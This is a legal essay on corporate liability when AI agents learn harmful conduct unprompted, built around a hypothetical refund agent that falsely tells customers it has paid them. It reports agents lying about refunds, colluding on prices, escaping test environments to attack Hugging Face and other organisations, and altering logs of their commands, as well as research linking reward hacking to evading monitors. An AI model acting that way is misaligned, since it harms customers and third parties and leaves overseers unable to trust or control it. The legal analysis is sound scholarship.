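# Corporate Liability for Harmful Conduct That AI Agents Learn Unprompted

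## When an AI agent does wrong and nobody told it to

Corporate liability law determines when a company is legally responsible for a wrong. Its rules were developed for companies that act through people. When a director or employee cheats a customer, for example, a court decides whether the company cheated too. These rules are harder to apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, such as sending messages, trading or running code. Companies now give agents work that employees used to do, and agents sometimes harm people while pursuing their goals. Learned misconduct is such harmful conduct when the agent arrived at it through training or while pursuing its goal, and no person instructed or intended it.

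The question of who answers for it drew wide attention in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Nobody was quite sure who was liable, wrote Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*

### The refund agent

In a more ordinary, hypothetical case, a retailer puts an AI agent in charge of customer service. The agent reads refund requests, checks orders, replies to customers and can send money back. It runs on a model that another company trained. The retailer chose money kept as the agent's measure of success, and the other company's training software keeps adjusting the agent to raise that score. In time the agent learns to tell customers that it has sent their refunds when it has not. As a result, 100,000 customers each lose £100 that the retailer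 owed them, £10 million in all. No employee told the agent to deceive anyone or knew that it was doing so.

Both the setting and the conduct are realistic. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, includes an agent that processes refunds among the examples in its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had lied to customers about refunds while running a simulated vending business.

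An employee who knowingly sent the retailer's false messages would commit a crime. Under English law, a person commits fraud by false representation if they dishonestly make an untrue or misleading statement, know that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intend a gain for someone or a loss to someone else. A clerk who wrote "your refund is on its way" to keep £100 for the shop, knowing that it was false, would meet that definition.

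### How a score can teach deception

Developers train modern AI models partly by having them make many varied attempts at a task. Software scores each attempt, and the training procedure then changes the model's internal numbers to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. As this cycle repeats, the model comes to use whichever methods score best, without anyone writing down which method it should use.

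Suppose, for illustration, that each customer asks for £100 that the retailer owes. An agent that pays keeps nothing. An agent that refuses outright keeps £50 per customer on average if half of them complain to a manager and win. Now suppose that a few replies, largely by chance, tell the customer that a refund is on its way when the agent has issued none. Most people wait and then forget. If only one in ten comes back to insist, the agent keeps £90 on average. The false reply scores higher than either paying or openly refusing, so training makes it more common. The retailer presumably wanted fewer undeserved refunds, but it measured money kept, which rises just as much when deserved refunds fall.

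Researchers call this reward hacking. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes it as optimising an outcome in a way that the developers did not intend, and perhaps did not expect or want. A model that plans its own steps may also work out during a single task, without further training, that skipping a refund serves the goal in its instructions.

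Here, "learn" means only that the conduct became more frequent because it scored well, or that the agent settled on it as a step towards its goal. A separate and much harder question is whether the agent also knows, in a sense a court would accept, that its statement is false.

### The same message with a different history

A false message about a refund could reach a customer for several reasons, and most of them give the law little trouble.

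If a manager orders the agent to send it, that is misuse, and the agent is the manager's instrument, much as a forged letter would be. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, made the same point on the Oxford Law Blogs in 2019 about employees who deliberately design an algorithm to break the law. He thought existing doctrine was adequate for them because the law can attribute the guilty employee's conduct to the company. But he expected that in most cases there would be no such employee.

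Or the payment system might drop its connection while the program goes on reporting success, which is an ordinary software fault. The customer loses the same £100, but the fault serves no goal, and a similar fault might as easily have paid the customer twice. An engineer can often trace it to a line of code and correct it. Learned misconduct is harder to correct because it has no such line and persists because it serves the agent's goal. An engineer who blocks one false phrase may see the agent switch to another with the same effect.

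The hardest line to draw is between misconduct an agent learned on its own and misconduct that someone invited with a deliberately vague instruction. Vague instructions are normal. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask permission and whether it may hand work to others. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that anticipating every scenario is impractical and that the resulting gaps leave room for harmful side effects.

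Silence about methods therefore proves very little. It amounts to a wink when the manager suspects that the agent will deceive customers, wants the money and deliberately avoids asking. That manager has a blameworthy state of mind, even if an innocent manager would have given the same written instruction word for word. Because the difference lies in what the manager knew or suspected, a case can change over time. Suppose a supervisor at the retailer reads the complaints in March, understands what the agent is doing and leaves it running until June. The messages sent before March are learned misconduct, but from March onwards the supervisor knew about the deception and let it continue.

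### Act, guilty mind and attribution

Most serious offences require both an act and a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. *Mens rea* is the intent, knowledge, recklessness or dishonesty that the particular offence requires. Recklessness roughly means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. Someone who picks up another person's umbrella by mistake lacks the *mens rea* for theft.

A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts, sue and stand trial, but it cannot itself type a false message or know that the message is false. The law therefore uses rules of attribution, which state whose acts and whose state of mind count as the company's own. If a director lies to investors and the rule covers directors, the company has lied to investors. Legal systems differ a good deal over whose conduct should count, but until now they have mostly agreed that the conduct would start with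 a human being.

When the refund agent sends a false message, there may be no person who knew it was false, since software has replaced the clerk who would have known. An AI system is not a legal person in English law, so nobody can sue or prosecute the agent itself. English fraud law covers false statements made to machines, so a person who enters false details into an automated system commits the offence just as if a human had read them. It has no matching provision for false statements that originate with a machine, and the offence still depends on what the person making the statement knew.

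### Punishment and compensation

A company can be held liable for a wrong in two quite different ways. One is criminal prosecution, in which the state must normally prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Its purpose is to condemn the conduct, punish it and deter others. A company can't go to prison, so the punishment is usually a fine, and the conviction also damages the company's reputation.

In a civil case, the injured person sues and has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The main purpose is compensation, which means putting the victim, as far as money can, in the position they would have been in without the harm. Much civil liability doesn't require a guilty mind. Negligence, the most common claim for accidental harm, requires a duty to take care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm of a foreseeable kind that resulted from the failure. Regulators' penalties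 fall somewhere between civil and criminal liability. According to the CMA, a company that breaks UK consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate the consumers affected.

Any customer who finds out can demand the £100, since the retailer owed it all along. But few people go to court over £100, and these customers believe that the money is coming. Private claims work badly when 100,000 people each lose a small amount, which is part of the reason for having prosecutors and regulators.

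### How wide the responsibility gap is

Writers on AI and law use the terms "responsibility gap" and "liability gap" for cases where an AI system causes harm and no person or company is liable. The Law Commission gives an example very close to the refund case. A company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products win more investment, and it makes them. No human checks the messages. The relevant offence requires that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. Knowledge is difficult to prove because nobody at the company read the statements. Recklessness is also difficult to prove because the company may not have foreseen the risk, or may have had decent grounds for thinking it remote. If the prosecution proves neither, there is no crime, even though investors relied on false statements when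 they signed agreements. The analysis also assumes, in the prosecution's favour, that the company "made" the statements its software sent.

Diamantis argued that the law derives a company's state of mind from those of its employees, so each job that passes from an employee to an algorithm leaves a court with less basis for finding the company guilty. He feared that companies would therefore automate too early, since harm done by software would carry less legal risk than the same harm done by staff. The hacking incidents of 2026 gave this worry some support. Tucker (2026) reported in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that some legal experts told the Associated Press that criminal investigations would face an extremely high burden, with no evidence that anyone had designed the models to hack.

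Other lawyers think the gap is exaggerated, at least in civil law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement from July 2026, starts from the premise that AI systems cannot be liable and that people and companies must be. In the law firm Freshfields' summary, it concludes that English law can generally deal with the resulting claims without a new regime for AI. According to the Law Gazette, Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, explained that in practice someone has decided to use the AI, and that this decision is usually the cause of the harm. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, reasoned along similar lines to Tucker, saying that a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked does not intend what the tiger does next but knows that it could happen. Consumer law goes further. The CMA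 tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if someone else designed the agent.

These replies are strong, and the retailer could not expect to avoid liability for its customers' losses. But they do not cover two cases. The first, which Lavy himself acknowledged, is harm that follows when the decision to deploy was reasonable and nobody was negligent. The second is crime, since the Taskforce's statement deals with non-deliberate harms in private law and does not address whether the retailer is guilty of fraud. The gap therefore looks widest for serious offences that require knowledge or dishonesty.

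The law need not close this gap just because it exists. The Law Commission points out that plenty of harm leaves no one liable even when only humans are involved, and that a gap matters if it defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability. Someone who thinks only those who chose to do wrong should be punished may be content for the retailer to repay £10 million and keep a clean record, while someone who sees criminal law mainly as a deterrent will be less satisfied.

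### Deployers, developers and four possible rules

At least two kinds of company might be liable. The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI agent to work, in this case the retailer, which chose the score and could have read the messages. The developer is the organisation that trains the model on which the agent runs. It shaped the model's general tendency to deceive and could have tested for it. Separate firms often prepare the data, adapt the model or build the software around it. A developer that uses its own agent internally is also the deployer, as OpenAI was when its system escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

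Four rules are the main candidates for the refund case.

- Under the identification model, a company is guilty only if a sufficiently senior person in it committed the offence, so the court would look for a director or top manager of the retailer who took part in the fraud.
- Under the vicarious model, which US lawyers call *respondeat superior*, the company answers for what those acting for it do in the course of their work, and the argument would be over whether the agent's conduct counts in the same way.
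- Under the failure-to-prevent model, the company is guilty when someone acting for it commits a listed wrong, unless it proves that its precautions were reasonable, which turns attention to how the retailer tested and supervised the agent.
- Under strict liability, in the sense of a duty to pay for harm caused however careful the defendant was, the retailer would owe the £10 million and the court would not ask about guilt.

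The choice between them depends largely on four points. The first is whether a rule gives the retailer reason to monitor its agent or reason to avoid looking. The second is how the rule treats behaviour that nobody foresaw and nobody can explain afterwards. The third is who must prove what, which matters a great deal when the companies hold nearly all the records. The fourth is whether pressure on deployers leads developers to spend more on safety, which matters because the retailer cannot retrain the underlying model.

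## What agents have learned to do without being told

The refund agent is hypothetical, but researchers have watched AI systems learn very similar conduct, first in simulated markets and more recently on other people's computers. The wording of each agent's instructions matters as much as what the agent did, because conduct that someone ordered or invited is not learned misconduct.

### Trading and pricing programs

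The early evidence comes from finance and pricing. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, put a learning agent into a simulated market and rewarded it only for profit. The agent also had holdings outside the market whose value depended on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from the market's trades. It learned to move the benchmark through its trades, giving up profit on those trades to gain on its outside holdings. A human trader who did this on purpose would risk a charge of market manipulation.

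In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two simple learning programs repeatedly sell competing products in a simulated market. Each program could see past prices and tried to raise its own profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Prices nevertheless settled well above the competitive level. If competition would have earned the sellers £100 and a perfect cartel £200, the programs typically earned between £170 and £190.

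High prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too, and both gradually raised their prices back to the old level. Human cartels discipline members who cheat in the same way, which makes undercutting unprofitable.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so the result seemed somewhat remote from real shops. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) largely removed that objection in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They gave the pricing job to GPT-4, an off-the-shelf language model, and told it to prioritize the seller's long-run profit above all else. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents reached prices above the competitive level. The researchers tried two versions of the instruction, neither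 of which mentioned collusion. One reminded the agents that a lower price usually sells more, while the other told them to avoid anything that undermined profitability. Under the second version, prices were higher and the agents wrote more often about avoiding a price war. A retailer could easily write either instruction without thinking about competition law.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that simulated trading programs learned to hold back from using private information aggressively, which kept profits high for all of them. In some conditions, the programs did this by retaliating against aggressive trading. In others, they held back without retaliation because they shared a flaw in how they learned: each gave up too quickly on aggressive strategies that had once gone badly. Other investors lose money in both cases,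 although the second involves nothing resembling a plan.

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, warn that manipulation and "tacit" collusion (collusion without any agreement) can occur regardless of human intent. Collusion raises a different legal problem from manipulation because competition law mainly prohibits agreements between competitors, and sellers who independently keep their prices high usually break no law. Programs that never communicated may therefore have harmed customers through conduct that would not be an offence if people did it.

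### The simulated vending business

That excuse doesn't apply when agents email each other to agree on prices, as they have done repeatedly in Vending-Bench. In this test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers. Its score is the final bank balance. A single run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed.

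Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that lied about refunds, was instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after one year, BusinessDay reported. It finished with just over $8,000 on average across five runs, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism. In its end-of-year review, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars, Claude World reported. According to the same account, it also falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them and got a 40% price cut. In a version of the test with three rival agents, it recruited all of them into a price-fixing cartel.

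Later models varied in how much they deceived and colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, had also lied about refunds and formed cartels, while Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Opus 4.8 also earned less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspected that this was because it wrote so much reasoning that it kept running out of working memory, rather than because it was more honest. Deception returned in the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that it invented a rival quote to put pressure on a supplier, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

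In July 2026 Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in charge of competing simulated vending machines and let them email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). It won the round with about $7,400, narrowly ahead of Opus 5. Running a business alone, Opus 5 averaged a record $11,182. Its methods included inventing supplier bids and ignoring refund complaints, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

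The instruction may explain some of this conduct. "Do whatever it takes" invites misconduct more than a plain request for profit does, and if a sales manager said it to a clerk, a jury might well hear permission to cheat. The agents may also have treated the exercise as a game, since *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models knew they were in a simulation. These are serious weaknesses, and the tests provide little evidence of how the same models would behave for a retailer that told them to raise revenue while treating customers honestly.

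But the instruction does not explain everything, because it did not mention refunds, suppliers or cartels, and the agents found those methods themselves. Models taking the same test also behaved quite differently, which suggests that their training had a large effect too. The instruction is also fairly realistic. The invented retailer never told its agent to do whatever it takes, but it scored the agent on money kept and did not penalize lying, which may have much the same effect.

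### Agents with real email accounts

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents outside simulation. They gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions. One agent had no tool for deleting an email it was supposed to keep confidential, so it disabled its whole email program.

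In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. To a reader, such a report looks exactly like the retailer's false refund message, but it could be an ordinary mistake, and the study does not establish that the false reports served any goal. People started most of the agents' actions, many of the failures followed deliberate attempts to cause them, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. They also refused some improper requests, including one to help fake an email's sender. The study is good evidence that agents with real access can do damage, but much weaker evidence of learned misconduct.

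### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a piece of software inside a sealed-off computing environment and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to public products to see what the models could do without them. The instructions made clear that an agent should use only one specified weakness in its target and would fail if it used another route, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

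The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they found a way onto the internet and discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents used the service to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and they divided up work and handed out assignments. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the test's scoring software worked so that they could trick it.

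An agent's reasoning trace is the text that its model writes while working towards an action. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a trace in which an agent noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential. "This is arguably unauthorized," it wrote, before returning to its goal of solving the task. METR found that agents commonly recognised the attack as out of scope and joined in anyway, partly to help the other agents. If an employee had written such notes, they would be strong evidence for a prosecutor, but it is unclear how a court would treat them when a machine wrote them.

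The attack did not raise the agents' scores. They had already worked out the hidden codes within hours, by an improper route. They kept going because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the codes, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI reported in its technical account that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. The agents also got into a few accounts and systems belonging to users of other services, and later into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

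OpenAI was both developer and deployer, yet Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing its source. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about activity on its systems led OpenAI to investigate, and by the next day it had connected that activity to the intrusion. It told Hugging Face and made its involvement public on 21 July.

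OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the shared service, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The response leaders did not realise at the time that the agents had been communicating, or what that implied.

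This case is better documented than any in the vending tests, and the instruction is much less of a problem because it ruled out the shortcuts the agents were after. METR took no payment from OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, though with heavy help from AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential material from the report. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also interfered with the evidence by making the record show a different command from the one they ran. The instances METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

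OpenAI stresses that the conditions were unusual. The model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. When OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, it found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. This is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but it also means that the deployer's set-up can greatly change how an agent behaves.

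### Anthropic and Meta look at their own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The agents were told to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information, and that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company that supplied the environment, had left the internet connection open.

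At first, then, the agents had some excuse. What they did once the evidence changed is more revealing.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, including one at a security company. Its reasoning noted early on that doing this on the real internet would not be acceptable, and then concluded that the internet it could see was fake.
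- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it concluded that the company was real, it stopped.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The earliest intrusions, in April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic had written the prompt and supplied the model, and Irregular had supplied the environment, so there is some room for argument about which of them was the deployer.

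Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it still blamed the faulty set-up, but also faulted the models for reasoning that explained away unwelcome evidence and for "recklessness", meaning a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. The word resembles a legal term that applies to persons, but Anthropic used it to describe software.

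Meta's case followed in early August. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness in another organisation's system after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter to Meta's chief executive with questions about the company's containment and its real-time detection of unusual behaviour. Irregular was the contractor in both Meta's and Anthropic's cases and made a similar mistake each time, so the two incidents are not entirely independent evidence of how easily such incidents happen.

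### Evidence that training is a cause

These incidents don't show why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI and Anthropic both looked for the cause in training and found reward hacking. OpenAI described an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the set-up to copy the original and received a high score, so training reinforced the method. OpenAI found that this more elaborate kind of cheating had become more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. This is consistent with reward hacking in training leading to such incidents, but a trend in one company's training run cannot prove it.

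In something closer to a controlled experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. It then placed the model in simulated scenarios, some based on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated confinement and attack simulated outside companies. It would also tamper with its own scoring and evade safety monitoring. In the cybersecurity scenarios, the same model before this training and several models that Anthropic sells misbehaved less. Because the extra training was the main difference between the two versions of the model, the experiment is good evidence that rewarding small cheats can produce much more serious misconduct in a different setting.

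Nobody had asked the model to attack anyone, and it learned to cheat on tasks that Anthropic had come across in its ordinary work. When Anthropic checked its training environments in the spring of 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

### Outside the hacking tests

An agent ordered to hack something may be more likely than most to hack the wrong thing, but that objection applies less to the Medicare case. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reported that the agent bypassed the portal's access controls and obtained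 non-public files.

The known harm was limited. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may also have been affected. Officials were angriest that OpenAI had taken months to disclose the incident.

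In a milder case at Meta, an engineer used an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer on the company forum without permission. A second employee followed its advice, which let staff see company and user data they weren't authorised to see for nearly two hours, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta said that no one had misused user data. The agent's only unauthorised act was posting the answer, and a person took the step that exposed the data. An AI coding agent did more direct harm in 2026 when it deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company. Neither agent appears to have deceived anyone, and the deletion may have been more a mistake than a strategy learned because it scored well. A court would still have to decide who was responsible for an act that no one had ordered.

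### Counting incidents

Reports accumulated quickly after July. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the latest four involved financial, medical and government data, and that OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. METR separately documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

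A company that deploys an agent can no longer say that such conduct is unheard of, although that does not settle whether a particular act was legally foreseeable. How often it happens in ordinary commercial use is much less clear. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but that figure is from hacking tests with safeguards removed, which are very different from commercial tasks such as handling refunds. Counts of 19 or 44 incidents cannot be converted to rates because there is no total to divide them by.

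The evidence can also overstate or understate how often agents misbehave. Hacking tests with impossible tasks probably produce far more misconduct than ordinary work does, but the known cases come largely from a few developers that searched their own records, and some victims did not know that anything had happened. Before these cases, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argued in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting systems do not collect enough information to explain what agents do, such as the prompts that users gave them. The retailer's case would be especially easy to miss because its customers believe that their money is on the way, its sales figures look good, and an agent's polite emails do not trigger security alarms.

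## The identification model: no company guilt without a guilty manager

Under the traditional English rule, a company is guilty of a serious offence only if the offence was committed by someone senior enough to count as the company. Judges call that person the company's "directing mind and will".

### A shilling off Radiant

In September 1969 a Tesco supermarket in Northwich, England, advertised a shilling off giant packets of Radiant washing powder on a poster in its window. The reduced packets had run out, and the evening before, an assistant had filled the shelf with full-price ones without telling the store manager. The manager wrote "All special offers O.K." in the shop's record book without checking the shelf. A pensioner who came in for the offer had to pay full price and complained to an inspector.

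Advertising a lower price than the shop charged was an offence even if nobody meant to mislead. But a company had a defence if it could prove that "another person" was to blame and that it had taken all reasonable precautions. Tesco blamed the store manager, so the courts had to decide whether he counted as another person or as Tesco itself.

In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided that the store manager was a separate person from the company and acquitted Tesco. Lord Reid, one of the judges, reasoned that a company has no mind and must act through living people. When someone at the top acts, "his mind is the mind of the company". Lord Reid included the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers, along with anyone to whom the board had given full discretion over part of its functions. Tesco had hundreds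 of stores, and their managers took orders from branch inspectors, who answered to area controllers, regional directors and finally the board.

An MP soon complained that nobody had expected a large firm to escape by blaming one of its managers. The minister replied that the law still protected shoppers (Hansard, 1971). Lord Reid had already considered whether the rule favoured big companies over small shopkeepers, who have no manager to blame. He thought it did not, because prosecutors could charge the store manager, who was the shopkeeper's counterpart. That reasoning fails for the refund agent, because software now does the job and there may be no counterpart to charge.

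### From directors to senior managers

The rule became more flexible in 1995. Two investment managers at Meridian, a Hong Kong fund company, used funds under its management to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company. New Zealand law required an investor to give notice once it knew that it held such a stake. Meridian gave no notice, and its board did not know about the stake.

The Privy Council, a London court, then heard final appeals from New Zealand. In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), it held that Meridian knew about a stake it had acquired because its chief investment officer knew, whether or not he was its directing mind. Lord Hoffmann wrote that there is "no such thing as the company as such", "only the applicable rules". The court accepted that the ordinary rules of attribution sometimes defeat the purpose of a statute, and that a court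 may then work out a special rule. In this case, the rule attributed to Meridian the knowledge of the person who had acquired the stake with the company's authority.

A prosecutor in the refund case could try to build on this by arguing that, if fraud law fails unless a court looks at whoever handled the refunds, the court should attribute to the retailer the "knowledge" of the AI agent that handled them. To agree, a court would first have to accept that software can know that a statement is false. That is a much bigger step than moving from a director to an investment officer, because nobody doubted that Meridian's investment officer could know things.

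Parliament widened the rule in a different way. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty of fraud, bribery and other listed economic crimes if a senior manager committed them while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. On 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced section 196 and extended the same test to every offence.

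A senior manager is an "individual" who plays a significant role either in deciding how to manage or organise the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in actually managing or organising them. Job titles do not decide who qualifies. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) suggests that regional managers, heads of business divisions and senior finance staff might all do so. The Law Commission, whose work led to the reform, thought that the manager of a single store usually would not, so the result in Tesco's case might well be the same on that point today.

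Hargreaves (2026) stresses in *Section 250* that there is no defence of reasonable procedures. The training courses and weekly inspections that helped Tesco in 1971 would therefore not save a company whose senior manager had committed fraud. The company does not have to benefit either. It can be guilty even when it is the manager's victim, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). Much will depend on which cases prosecutors bring. By late May 2026 they had brought none under section 196, Slaughter and May reported, so the courts had not yet tested who counts as a senior manager.

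The extension to all offences could matter when AI agents hack. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives unauthorised computer access as an example of an offence that now counts against the company if a senior manager directs or authorises it. But authorising a test is different from authorising what an agent does outside it. In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies had told agents to attack simulated or sealed-off targets, and the agents went on to attack real organisations.

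### Why supporters want a guilty person

A fraud conviction marks a company as a cheat, and supporters of the model think nobody deserves that label without having chosen to do wrong. A company can choose only through people, so they conclude that some person must have made the choice. Lord Reid wanted the law to separate employers who were in some way at fault from those who were wholly blameless. He rejected the argument that punishing careful employers makes them more careful, asking "if he has done all he can how can he do more?"

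The label also loses its value if courts apply it too freely. If a retailer with honest managers were convicted of fraud because of what its software had learned, customers could no longer tell it from a retailer whose managers had set out to defraud them.

Even if no individual is guilty, the retailer still owes its customers £10 million, and the CMA can fine it under consumer law without proving fraud. Supporters of the model think civil law and regulators should deal with honest error, and criminal courts with wickedness.

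The identification model's other attraction is certainty. If only a few people's crimes can become the company's crimes, the board knows whom to choose carefully and supervise closely. A company that answered for every employee or program could never be sure it was safe from liability.

This last argument suited the 1971 rule better than the current law. Meridian made the answer depend on the purpose of each statute. That may produce fair results, but as a contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2021) complained, it gives judges and litigants too little guidance. The meanings of "significant role" and "substantial part" are also open to argument. The moral argument has lost some force too, because a company can now be guilty of a fraud that its board expressly forbade. But every version of the rule has required a human wrongdoer.

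### Three versions of the refund case

Suppose first that no manager at the retailer knew what the agent was doing. The head of customer operations, who is senior enough to meet the statutory definition, chose to score the agent on how much money it kept. Refund costs fell, which the manager read as a sign that the agent was good at catching undeserved claims. That may have been negligent, but the manager did not know that any message was or might be false. No individual committed fraud, so there is no offence to attribute to the retailer under section 250.

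The recent reforms make no difference here, because in this version nobody committed a crime. The 2023 Act widened the group of people whose economic crimes count against the company, and the 2026 Act extended the same test to all other crimes. The agent itself probably does not count as a senior manager, although it runs all the refunds and perhaps a substantial part of the business. A senior manager must be an "individual", which in English legislation ordinarily means a human being. An AI system is not a legal person either, so it cannot commit the offence that section 250 requires.

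Knowledge spread across several people would not be enough either. The complaints team might know that customers were still waiting for their money, and the finance team might know that refund costs had halved, without anyone putting the two facts together. Cronin's *Corporate Criminal Liability Discussion Paper Response* criticises the law for missing cases like this, where the harm comes from the organisation rather than any one person. Cronin's example is payment protection insurance, which British firms widely mis-sold. Even if the law had treated the selling as fraud, the employees were not dishonest, because they were following company policy and industry practice. Cronin would let courts presume that the company itself intended the gain from its misleading statements, unless the company rebutted the presumption. That might reach the retailer, but supporters of the identification model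 would say that it invents a guilty mind.

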